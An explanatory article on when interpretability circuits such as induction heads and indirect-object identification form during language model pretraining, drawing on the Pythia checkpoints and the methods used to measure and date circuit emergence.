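# When circuits form during language model pretraining, and whether model size changes the timing

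## Circuits, checkpoints and the Pythia models

A circuit is the smallest part of a language model's computation that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task, such as repeating a pattern or making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits form without anyone designing them during pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage, the model processes billions of words of text while an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to improve its predictions of the next word.

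Most work on circuits examines a model only after pretraining has ended. Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, to find out when a circuit formed. To test whether size affects the timing, they need checkpoints from small and large models trained on the same text. The Pythia models, from the research organisation EleutherAI, come with such checkpoints, and most of the evidence comes from them.

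### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output lies a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this stack that later circuit papers build on. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the Pythia model with 70 million weights, 5,120 in the one with 12 billion). Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Every head and every MLP adds its result to the vector, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later component subtracts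 it again. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream:

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The logits are computed from the final vector, which is a sum, so a researcher can measure how much one head contributes to the logit of one word, or remove a single term and see what changes. Circuit research relies heavily on both methods. (This description leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

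Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a word when its attention weight there is high. Separate sets of learned parameters control where a head copies from and what it copies.

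An MLP works on one position at a time. It cannot read information from earlier positions, but it can compute more complicated functions of the information that attention heads have moved to its position.

### What makes something a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of a circuit. It represents the model as a graph, where the nodes are the model's components and the edges are the routes by which one component's output enters another's input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside the subgraph, running the model, and seeing how much of the behaviour remains.

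Wang and colleagues knock out a component by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences. Setting the output to zero gave them noisy results, and later components may depend on the average value. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, instead run the model on a corrupted prompt, which is similar to the original but calls for a different answer, and feed the resulting activations into every edge outside the circuit. The circuit is faithful if the model still gives the original answer, and its faithfulness score is the share of the model's task performance that remains. The circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test often corrupts more than 95% of them.

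A circuit in this sense always belongs to a task, which needs inputs, expected outputs and a numerical measure of success. The four tasks below recur throughout the literature on circuit formation. Researchers worked out the circuits for the second and third in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

### Induction

Given text of the form A B … A, an induction circuit raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". The mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models uses two heads:

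1. At "sat", a previous-token head attends to the word just before and adds to the running sum a record that "cat" preceded this position.
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions carrying the record "cat". That leads it to "sat", one place after the first "cat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" and raises its logit.

The induction head's key at "sat" has to contain information about the word before "sat", and the running sum contains that information only if an earlier layer has put it there. Models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads. Their heads do copy earlier words, but only to places where those words are plausible in general, regardless of which word followed which earlier in the text. A two-layer model with induction heads can continue even a repeated string of random tokens, which the statistics of English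 don't help to predict.

This two-head version is the simplest. Some induction heads match more than one preceding token, and Elhage and colleagues mention another construction that relies on position information stored in the running sum. Pythia uses rotary embedding, which does not store position there, so its induction heads probably use the previous-token route.

Weights are much harder to analyse directly in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability that the model predicts that token next. Most dates for when induction heads form rely on this definition, so they do not by themselves establish that the two-head mechanism is in place.

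### Indirect object identification

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of this type, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They then worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another with what it would have passed on a different prompt. A connection matters if patching it shrinks the gap between the two names' logits.

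They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Together the heads carry out a simple procedure, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. From input to output it runs like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. With the help of previous-token heads, they attend to the word after the first "John" (here "and").
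2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up this record and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads.
3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to names and copy what they attend to. The S-inhibition signal steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The signal in the second step has two parts, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position part has the larger effect. So this circuit uses the induction heads' output in an unexpected way, to point to a place in the sentence rather than to predict the next word as in the induction task.

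The remaining two classes are negative and backup name-mover heads. The two negative heads push the correct name's logit down, which may hedge against confident mistakes. The eight backup heads take over when the regular name-movers are missing. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because knocking out all the name-movers at once reduced the logit gap by just 5%.

When everything outside the 26 heads is knocked out, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit gap. This is a good result, but the account is still incomplete. A search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model 3.09 logits apart, compared with the full model's original logit gap of 3.56. The role of the MLPs is also largely unexplained. GPT-2 small can still do the task after losing any one of the MLPs after the first, but not after losing all of them.

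Pythia's version of the circuit is similar but not identical. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found name-mover, S-inhibition and induction heads in their usual roles, but no duplicate-token heads, which appear in the circuits of larger Pythia models. They also found that copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words already in the prompt, help Pythia by reducing the wrong name's logit. In GPT-2 small, these heads reduce the right name's logit instead.

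### Greater-than

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) give GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where only two-digit continuations above 32 make sense. They score the model by the total probability it assigns to years after the start year minus the total it assigns to all other years. Its average score is 81.7%.

Here the MLPs do most of the work, though they cannot begin without the heads, since the number 32 sits several words back. The circuit has two stages (counting the layers from 0, so that layer 11 is the last):

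1. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the prompt.
2. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn this into a preference for later years. MLP 8 acts mainly through the MLPs after it. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above 32, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty of them, which amounts to a limit on how long a war can last.

Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 together compute a rough greater-than comparison, but none of them computes it alone.

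Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01 in the input to everything outside it. The circuit still kept 89.5% of the model's performance. When they instead gave the altered year to the circuit and the true year to everything else, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. GPT-2 small also uses the same components on some prompts where they produce the wrong answer. If the prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and started in "17", the model still favours later years, although the war must have started earlier. Hanna and colleagues do not settle whether the MLPs compare numbers in general or look up memorised lists of years.

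In GPT-2, an MLP receives the output of the attention heads in its own layer, and MLP 9 depends on a layer-9 head this way. Pythia cannot have this same-layer dependency because each layer runs its heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so a head's output reaches only the MLPs in later layers.

### Subject-verb agreement

After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". Tigges and colleagues score the task as the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

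The agreement circuit consists mostly of MLPs, with little activity in the attention heads, although some head has to bring the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase. Tigges and colleagues find the circuit automatically, by scoring every edge in the model and keeping the most important ones. This produces a list of connections without named roles, so one can date when the ability and the circuit as a whole appear, but not when a particular type of head does.

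### The Pythia suite

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) aimed to build models that differed as little as possible except in size. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million. The training text is the Pile, a collection of mostly English documents from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, fiction and computer code. Each original size comes in two versions, one trained on the standard Pile and one on a Pile without near-duplicate documents. The models trained on each version of the Pile processed the same text in the same order.

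All the models use the same batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per update step. This is four to eight times the usual batch size for models under a billion parameters. Training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. At any given step, models of every size have therefore trained on the same amount of text, and models within each set have trained on the same documents.

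EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: step 0 (before any training), the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

| Update step | Training tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | under 0.001% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 256 | 537 million | 0.2% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
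| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| 16,000 | 33.6 billion | 11.2% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

The checkpoint schedule limits how precisely anyone can date a circuit. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens, and from step 1,000 on the gaps are about twice as long. If a circuit is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, researchers cannot determine from the checkpoints whether it formed suddenly or over most of the interval.

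The claim that the models differ only in size also needs some qualification. The peak learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the two largest. Larger models also don't always have more layers or attention heads. The 1B model has 16 layers with 8 heads each, while the 410M model has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

According to the *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card, EleutherAI added this model after the original suite, at the request of interpretability researchers, and trained it only on the deduplicated Pile. Pythia Paths, an independent website about the released checkpoints, reports that the repositories for the two smallest sizes, with the plain names pythia-14m and pythia-31m, held deduplicated-Pile models until late February 2026, and that standard-Pile models now have those names. An older study that loaded the plain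 names at every size would therefore have compared models trained on different versions of the Pile.

Comparing models of different sizes by step count can also be misleading in the early release of the suite, now called v0. According to the changelog in EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models in that release used batches of 4 million tokens, so each update step covered twice as much text as it did for the other sizes. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite with a uniform batch size.

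The original suite has only one training run per size and dataset, so a difference in timing between two sizes could be an accident of the random starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, all on the standard Pile, with new starting weights and newly shuffled text in each run. Pythia has no repeated runs of this kind above 410M.

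Researchers can use these checkpoints to study when each circuit appears, counted in training tokens, and whether it appears at the same point in a model of 70 million parameters as in one of 12 billion. They can also study how suddenly it forms, whether between consecutive checkpoints or over a long stretch of training.

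## What it means to say that a circuit has emerged

When researchers write that a circuit has "emerged" by some checkpoint, they may have any of four events in mind. Take indirect object identification, where the model should continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Going through the checkpoints in order, a researcher could look for the first one at which:

- the model succeeds at the task, preferring "Mary" to "John" by some margin (the behaviour date)
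- some heads act like name-mover heads when the researcher tests them individually (the pattern date)
- ablating those heads, or knocking them out, makes the model worse at the task (the ablation date)
- a small circuit keeps most of the model's performance when the researcher corrupts everything outside it (the circuit date)

The pattern and the behaviour can appear at different times. The pattern may come first, because name-mover heads are of little use until S-inhibition heads direct them to the right name. The behaviour may come first if the model begins with a cruder method. For example, a model that matches each verb to the nearest noun gets many agreement sentences right, but it fails on sentences that begin "The keys on the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural.

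Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, documented such a lag in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They tracked how often a head's strongest attention link joined two grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They also tracked accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The attention pattern rose sharply and levelled off before BLiMP accuracy jumped. When they added a training penalty that suppressed the pattern, the jump in accuracy did not follow. The pattern therefore seems necessary for the ability, but across training runs with different random seeds, models with a stronger pattern were not better at grammar.

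*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) found the same order in Pythia, where the grammatical attention pattern appeared just before BLiMP scores rose.

### Scoring the task

The behaviour date depends on how the researcher scores success. For indirect object identification, the usual score is the logit difference, averaged over prompts:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

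Greater-than and subject-verb agreement have several right answers, so Tigges and colleagues use probability differences there. For the war that began in 1732:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y from 33 to 99 − Σ p(y) for y from 00 to 32

They prefer logits where they have the choice, because logits may be better at revealing components that work against the right answer.

Logit difference and probability difference can give different dates for a circuit's emergence. Because of the softmax, a logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how large they are. If a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.2% and "John" 0.1%, the logit difference is 0.69, but the probability difference is only 0.001. A logit difference can therefore show a preference between two words while the model still gives some other word a higher probability.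 This makes it risky to compare emergence dates between a task scored in logits and one scored in probabilities.

Accuracy is a crude measure of whether a circuit has emerged, because it can miss large improvements. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested whether GPT-2 models could continue a repeated random sequence. They measured how often the model ranked the right token first (top-1 accuracy) and the right token's average rank. If the right token climbs from last place in the models' 50,257-token vocabulary to second, top-1 accuracy stays at zero. Judged by accuracy, a model they trained with a batch size of 512 appeared never to learn the task, but its average rank improved abruptly during training.

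### Scoring the heads

For induction heads, the standard measure is the prefix-matching score. The researcher gives the model a sequence of n random tokens (usually 50), followed by the same sequence again. At position i in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position i − n + 1, just after the current token's first occurrence. The score of head h is its average attention to that position:

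prefix-matching score(h) = (1/n) × Σ α_h(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here α_h(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores about 0.014.

Chance scores are higher in short contexts. Attention spread evenly over four tokens gives a score of 0.25, and random variation can push a head's score much higher. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention to find the threshold for a score to differ from chance at the 1% level. It was 0.72 for a context of four tokens, 0.35 for eight and 0.16 for sixteen. They concluded that their models with these context sizes had formed no induction heads, although some of the raw scores looked high.

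Aoyama and colleagues plot the score of the best head in each model, which can bias comparisons between model sizes. Pythia-70M has 48 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the best of 384 will tend to score higher than the best of 48 even if no head has learned anything. If the threshold for emergence is low enough, the circuit could seem to emerge earlier in the larger model by chance.

Tigges and colleagues use other scores for other types of head. For name-movers, they use the copy score, which leaves out attention and tests what the head would output if it attended fully to a name:

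copy score = share of names x that are among the top five tokens in W_U · LN(W_OV · r(x))

In this formula, r(x) is the running sum at the name's position after the first MLP, and W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head copies. LN is the model's final layer normalisation, and W_U turns the result into logits.

Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, get a succession score. Tigges and colleagues first compute a table of how much the head would raise each word y on attending to each word x:

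M = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E contains the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary, and MLP₀ is the first MLP. The test set consists of numbers, days of the week and months. The succession score is the share of items whose true successor has a higher value in M than any other item in the test set. For example, "Tuesday" counts as a success if the head raises "Wednesday" more than every other item, such as "Friday", "May" or "7".

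The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, and the copy and succession scores measure only what it outputs. A head could therefore have a perfect copy score and never attend to a name in a real prompt. Aoyama and colleagues also measured logit attribution, a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit. In some models they trained on artificial data, they found heads that scored low on prefix matching but high on logit attribution. They could not explain these heads, which may be doing induction by some other mechanism.

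To plot how a type of head develops, Tigges and colleagues sum the scores of all the heads in the circuit and normalise the sum across checkpoints. The resulting curves can mislead because they show when the behaviour rises in each model, but not how strong it is. A model whose successor heads are weak throughout could have the same curve as one whose successor heads are ten times stronger.

### Whether the model uses the heads

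A head can match the induction pattern and still contribute little to a task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in Pythia-6.9B and tested the model on few-shot tasks, with several worked examples in the prompt. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads. Accuracy fell far more when they ablated function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. Induction heads may still matter for other tasks, such as repeating text, so a date of emergence based on ablation applies only to the task tested.

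If removing a head does no damage, the model may still have been using it, because backup heads may have taken over, as they do in GPT-2 small. Setting a head's output to zero also changes the input to every later head, which may then attend to different words. Aoyama and Wilcox avoid this side effect by running the model twice. They record all the attention weights in the first run, then remove the head in the second run while holding the other heads to their recorded weights. In their experiments, this gave similar results to plain ablation.

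Aoyama and Wilcox also checked whether the heads with high pattern scores were the ones whose removal most changed how well the model's predictions matched human reading times. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, prefix-matching scores and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.7 on one set of reading data. But more than half of the checkpoints they tested showed no significant correlation, and none of the significant correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Although this result is only weak evidence about induction itself, because predicting reading times is very different from the tasks that circuits are supposed to explain, it does show that a pattern score cannot replace an ablation.

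Heads can also remain useful after losing the pattern. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size. Many strong early induction heads later lost the induction pattern. Some became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and ablating these no longer did harm. Others became duplicate-token heads that the model still depended on for induction, and a search based on the induction pattern alone would have missed these heads.

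For large models, evidence that the model uses a circuit is often weaker than evidence that the circuit's pattern is present. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads improve predictions in small models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

### Extracting a circuit

The most direct way to find a circuit is to corrupt each edge in turn and see whether the model's answer changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a study of training has to repeat the search for every checkpoint, size and task. Tigges and colleagues therefore use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a faster approximation that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It works as follows:

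1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and record the output of every component u in both runs. Call these outputs z_u and z′_u.
2. Turn the task score into a loss L by putting a minus sign in front of it, so that a higher loss means worse performance.
3. Blend the two prompts. If e and e′ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts, the blends are e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.
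4. For each blend, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every component v. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if v's input changed slightly.
5. Average the gradients over the blends and multiply by the change in u's output:

   score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), summed over the m blends

The score estimates how much the loss would rise if v received u's corrupted output instead of the original. An older version of the method computed the gradient only at the original prompt. If the loss is flat there, the gradient is close to zero and the edge looks unimportant, even if corrupting it completely would change the answer. Using blends helps because some of them are likely to fall where the loss isn't flat.

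The next task is to choose a set of edges. Tigges and colleagues build circuits greedily from the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, so that edges that hurt performance count as well. They then test how faithful the circuit is. Hanna and colleagues put faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m_c − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on the original prompts, b′ is its score on the corrupted prompts, and m_c is the circuit's score. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance, using a binary search over sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges. This takes about eleven tests in a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small. The search assumes that adding edges makes a circuit more faithful, which is usually but not always true, since some edges make the right answer less likely.

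Even with these shortcuts, Tigges and colleagues left Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute. For those two models, they report when the behaviours emerged but not when the circuits did.

A circuit extracted before the model can do the task means little. Suppose that an early checkpoint has a logit difference of 0.02 on the original prompts and −0.02 on the corrupted ones (made-up numbers, but typical of a model with no real preference). A subgraph with a logit difference of 0.012 then has a faithfulness of 0.032/0.04, or 80%, and passes the test, even though the preference it reproduces is negligible. The edge scores have the same problem, since they trace the causes of that tiny and probably accidental preference. Tigges and colleagues accept that circuits from such early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. The earliest part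 of their curves for name-movers and successor heads therefore depends on an unreliable choice of heads, because they add up scores only over heads that are in the circuit at each checkpoint.

A researcher also cannot date a circuit by finding the checkpoint where its components first resemble those of the final circuit. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still be much less faithful.

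### Turning a curve into a date

Each of these measures gives a curve over training, and the scores rarely jump straight from their lowest value to their highest. Olsson and colleagues found that heads' scores on repeated random text formed a continuum, although one group scored well above chance. A researcher needs a rule to pick an emergence point from such a curve, and the published rules differ.

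Aoyama and Wilcox take the first checkpoint c at which the score f exceeds a threshold τ:

emergence point = min {c : f(c) > τ}

They chose this rule because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the curve than rules based on slope. The threshold is a matter of judgement. Tigges and colleagues, for example, require a copy score above 10% before they count a head as a name-mover, while Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit when its attention to the correct position is more than 50 times a baseline. A head can also begin to change some time before it crosses the threshold. In every induction head Xu sampled, the output had begun to vary in more independent directions by the checkpoint where the head crossed the threshold.

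Chen and colleagues use the shape of the curve instead. Their "break" is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Each bracket is the rise in the score over an interval of length Δ, so the formula finds the point where the slope increases most, which is where the steep stretch of the curve begins. Aoyama and colleagues later described this rule as finding the sharpest slope, but the slope is sharpest somewhere inside that stretch.

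Aoyama and colleagues themselves fit three connected straight lines to the curve, one each for the initial flat period, the rise and the plateau. Their emergence point is the first knot, where the first two lines meet. (These knots are the data behind their fitted law for when induction heads form.)

The following prefix-matching scores are invented for illustration. They represent the best head in a Pythia model at eight of the released checkpoints:

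| Update step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Applied to this one curve, the rules give these dates:

| Rule | Update step | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First score above 0.1 | 2,000 | 4.2 billion |
| First knot of the three-piece fit | about 2,760 | 5.8 billion |
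| Greatest increase in slope (Δ = 1,000 steps) | 3,000 | 6.3 billion |
| Steepest slope | between 3,000 and 4,000 | 6.3 to 8.4 billion |
| First score above 0.5 | 4,000 | 8.4 billion |

The latest emergence point comes twice as late in training as the earliest, and the two come from different versions of the same threshold rule. Two studies with the same data could therefore report emergence points several billion tokens apart.

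Using one rule for every model removes only some of this disagreement. Suppose a second model's heads develop at the same time as the first's but are weaker, so that its score is exactly half as high at every checkpoint. The knot, the greatest increase in slope and the steepest slope all stay at the same steps. But the first score above 0.1 moves from step 2,000 to step 3,000, and the score never reaches 0.5. A threshold depends on strength as well as timing, so it can produce a difference between model sizes when the timing is identical. Rules based on the curve's shape avoid this problem, but they produce a date even for a score that only fluctuates around chance, because every curve that isn't a straight line has a steepest part.

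### What the checkpoints can resolve

No rule can recover what happened between two checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a model that crossed a threshold at step 520 would get the same date as one that crossed it at step 990, although the second needed almost twice as much text. A fitted knot can fall between checkpoints, as the one at step 2,760 does above, but the extra precision comes from assuming that the curve is made of straight lines.

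Pythia's early checkpoints are still unusually good. According to Xu, the first released checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and after 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Xu finds induction heads in OLMoE at that first checkpoint, so 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit on when they formed. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM, another open model, because its available checkpoints probably all come after the change they wanted to study. To see the early period in more detail, they trained their own small GPT-2 models and saved ten checkpoints within the first 256 million tokens.

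## The induction-head phase change

Induction heads were the first language model circuit for which researchers worked out when it forms during training. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear within a short window early on, in models with two to forty layers. The training loss and the models' use of context change in the same window. Olsson and colleagues called these changes together a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

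"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that induction heads form just as models become much better at using earlier text, and that this happens at about the same point in training for small and large models. The second, much stronger claim is that induction heads are responsible for most of what large models learn from context. The evidence for the first claim is considerably better.

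### The models and the measure

| Series | Layers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads per layer |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | the same |
| Smeared-key models and their controls | 1 and 2 | the same |
| Full-scale | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | 13M, 42M, 200M, 810M, 2.7B and 13B parameters, without embeddings |

The 34 models also include a second set of the small models, trained only on internet books. The small and full-scale models have a context of 8,192 tokens, four times Pythia's. Each update step covers about a million tokens, half as many as Pythia's, so training on the same amount of text takes about twice as many steps.

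The small models trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. Pythia's checkpoints after step 1,000 are about forty times as far apart in tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly at step numbers that double each time.

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this literature. Many authors use it for few-shot learning from worked examples. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly, for any improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measure it by comparing the loss at two positions, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

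in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The paper subtracts the loss at position 50 from the loss at position 500, which only reverses the sign of the score. It averages the score over the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens at every checkpoint. The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A score of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

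### What changes in the window

In models with more than one layer, the score is below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens. It rises abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. Over three quarters of the final score forms during this rise.

The final score is about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters, which surprised Olsson and colleagues. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that both models improve by similar amounts. Calculating the score from other token positions gave similar results. The large model may still be better at in-context learning, because its loss is already lower at token 50, and a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from there.

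Induction heads appear in the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues computed attention heads' prefix-matching scores on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. They found that the scores of a group of heads rose abruptly from low to high as the in-context learning score rose.

The training loss also changes during the window. It normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, but here it falls faster again for a while. This leaves a visible bump, the only place where the curve is not convex. Because the loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, a visible bump means that a great many predictions changed at about the same time. An ability such as arithmetic affects too few tokens for its arrival to be visible in the curve.

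Olsson and colleagues compared the predictions of models from before and after the window on the opening of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The later model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times and is split into several tokens. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

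They also recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 fixed tokens and used principal component analysis to reduce these long lists to two numbers. Training then becomes a path on a plane, and the path turns sharply during the window. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar event in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, where the loss drops suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit forms. (Why such learning is sudden is a separate problem.)

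The one-layer models have no induction heads and no bump, their path does not turn, and their in-context learning score never rises much.

### Why one layer is not enough

To predict "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head uses information stored at "sat" that the previous word was "cat". A one-layer model has no earlier layer to store that information, so a query for "cat" has nothing to match at "sat".

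Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a proof. They consider inputs of the form

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where every f is 0 or 1, and every e is 0 except for one, which is "?". The correct output at the end is the f that follows the earlier "?". A one-layer head computes a weighted average over the input, and the weight it gives to each f cannot depend on the e just before it. The f tokens can therefore affect the head's output only through two quantities, their weighted average and their total weight, and both are the same wherever the earlier "?" stands. Since the "?" could point to any of the f tokens, these summaries would have to contain all k of them. If the model has h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, this requires

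h × m × p ≥ c × n

where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The theorem shows how the required size grows, but doesn't by itself explain why the one-layer model of Olsson and colleagues failed. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and an assumed 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than the context length of 8,192. A one-layer model of that size might in principle be able to do the task, but it would need an elaborate encoding of the whole context, and training did not produce one.

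### Moving the date with smeared keys

One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so their failure is weak evidence that the missing induction heads explain the missing phase change. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared-key" models, each head replaces the key at position j with a blend of that key and the one before it:

k_j → s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

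Each head learns its own s = σ(α), where α is a trainable number and the sigmoid function σ keeps s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 this is ordinary attention. With a smaller s, the key at "sat" includes part of the key for "cat". A query for "cat" then matches at "sat", and the head still copies "sat" because only the keys have changed. One head can therefore do what normally takes two heads in successive layers.

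Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer smeared-key models, each with an ordinary control model trained in the same way. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, while its control did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its control. In both cases, the induction heads and the rise in the in-context learning score appeared together. They write that the change also comes earlier in deeper models, but they present results only for one and two layers.

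This experiment is the paper's most informative evidence about what determines when induction heads form. The smeared-key models and their controls processed the same text under the same training schedule, so neither the text nor the schedule alone can determine the timing. By the time the two-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, its control had also processed enough text to make induction worth learning but had not yet formed the circuit. At least part of the delay in an ordinary model therefore comes from the difficulty of getting information about the previous token into the keys, which takes two cooperating heads. The experiment doesn't show what causes the rest of the delay, and it doesn't test the effect of model size, because the smeared-key models are almost exactly as large as their controls.

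A later experiment on an artificial task supports the same conclusion. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) modified attention so that each head could blend the keys of neighbouring tokens, and also their values. They trained models on random sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model had great difficulty with this task, while an ordinary two-layer model learned it perfectly. A one-layer model with blending also learned it perfectly, and much faster than the two-layer model, despite having half as many parameters. Increasing the ordinary model from two layers to four did not speed up learning.

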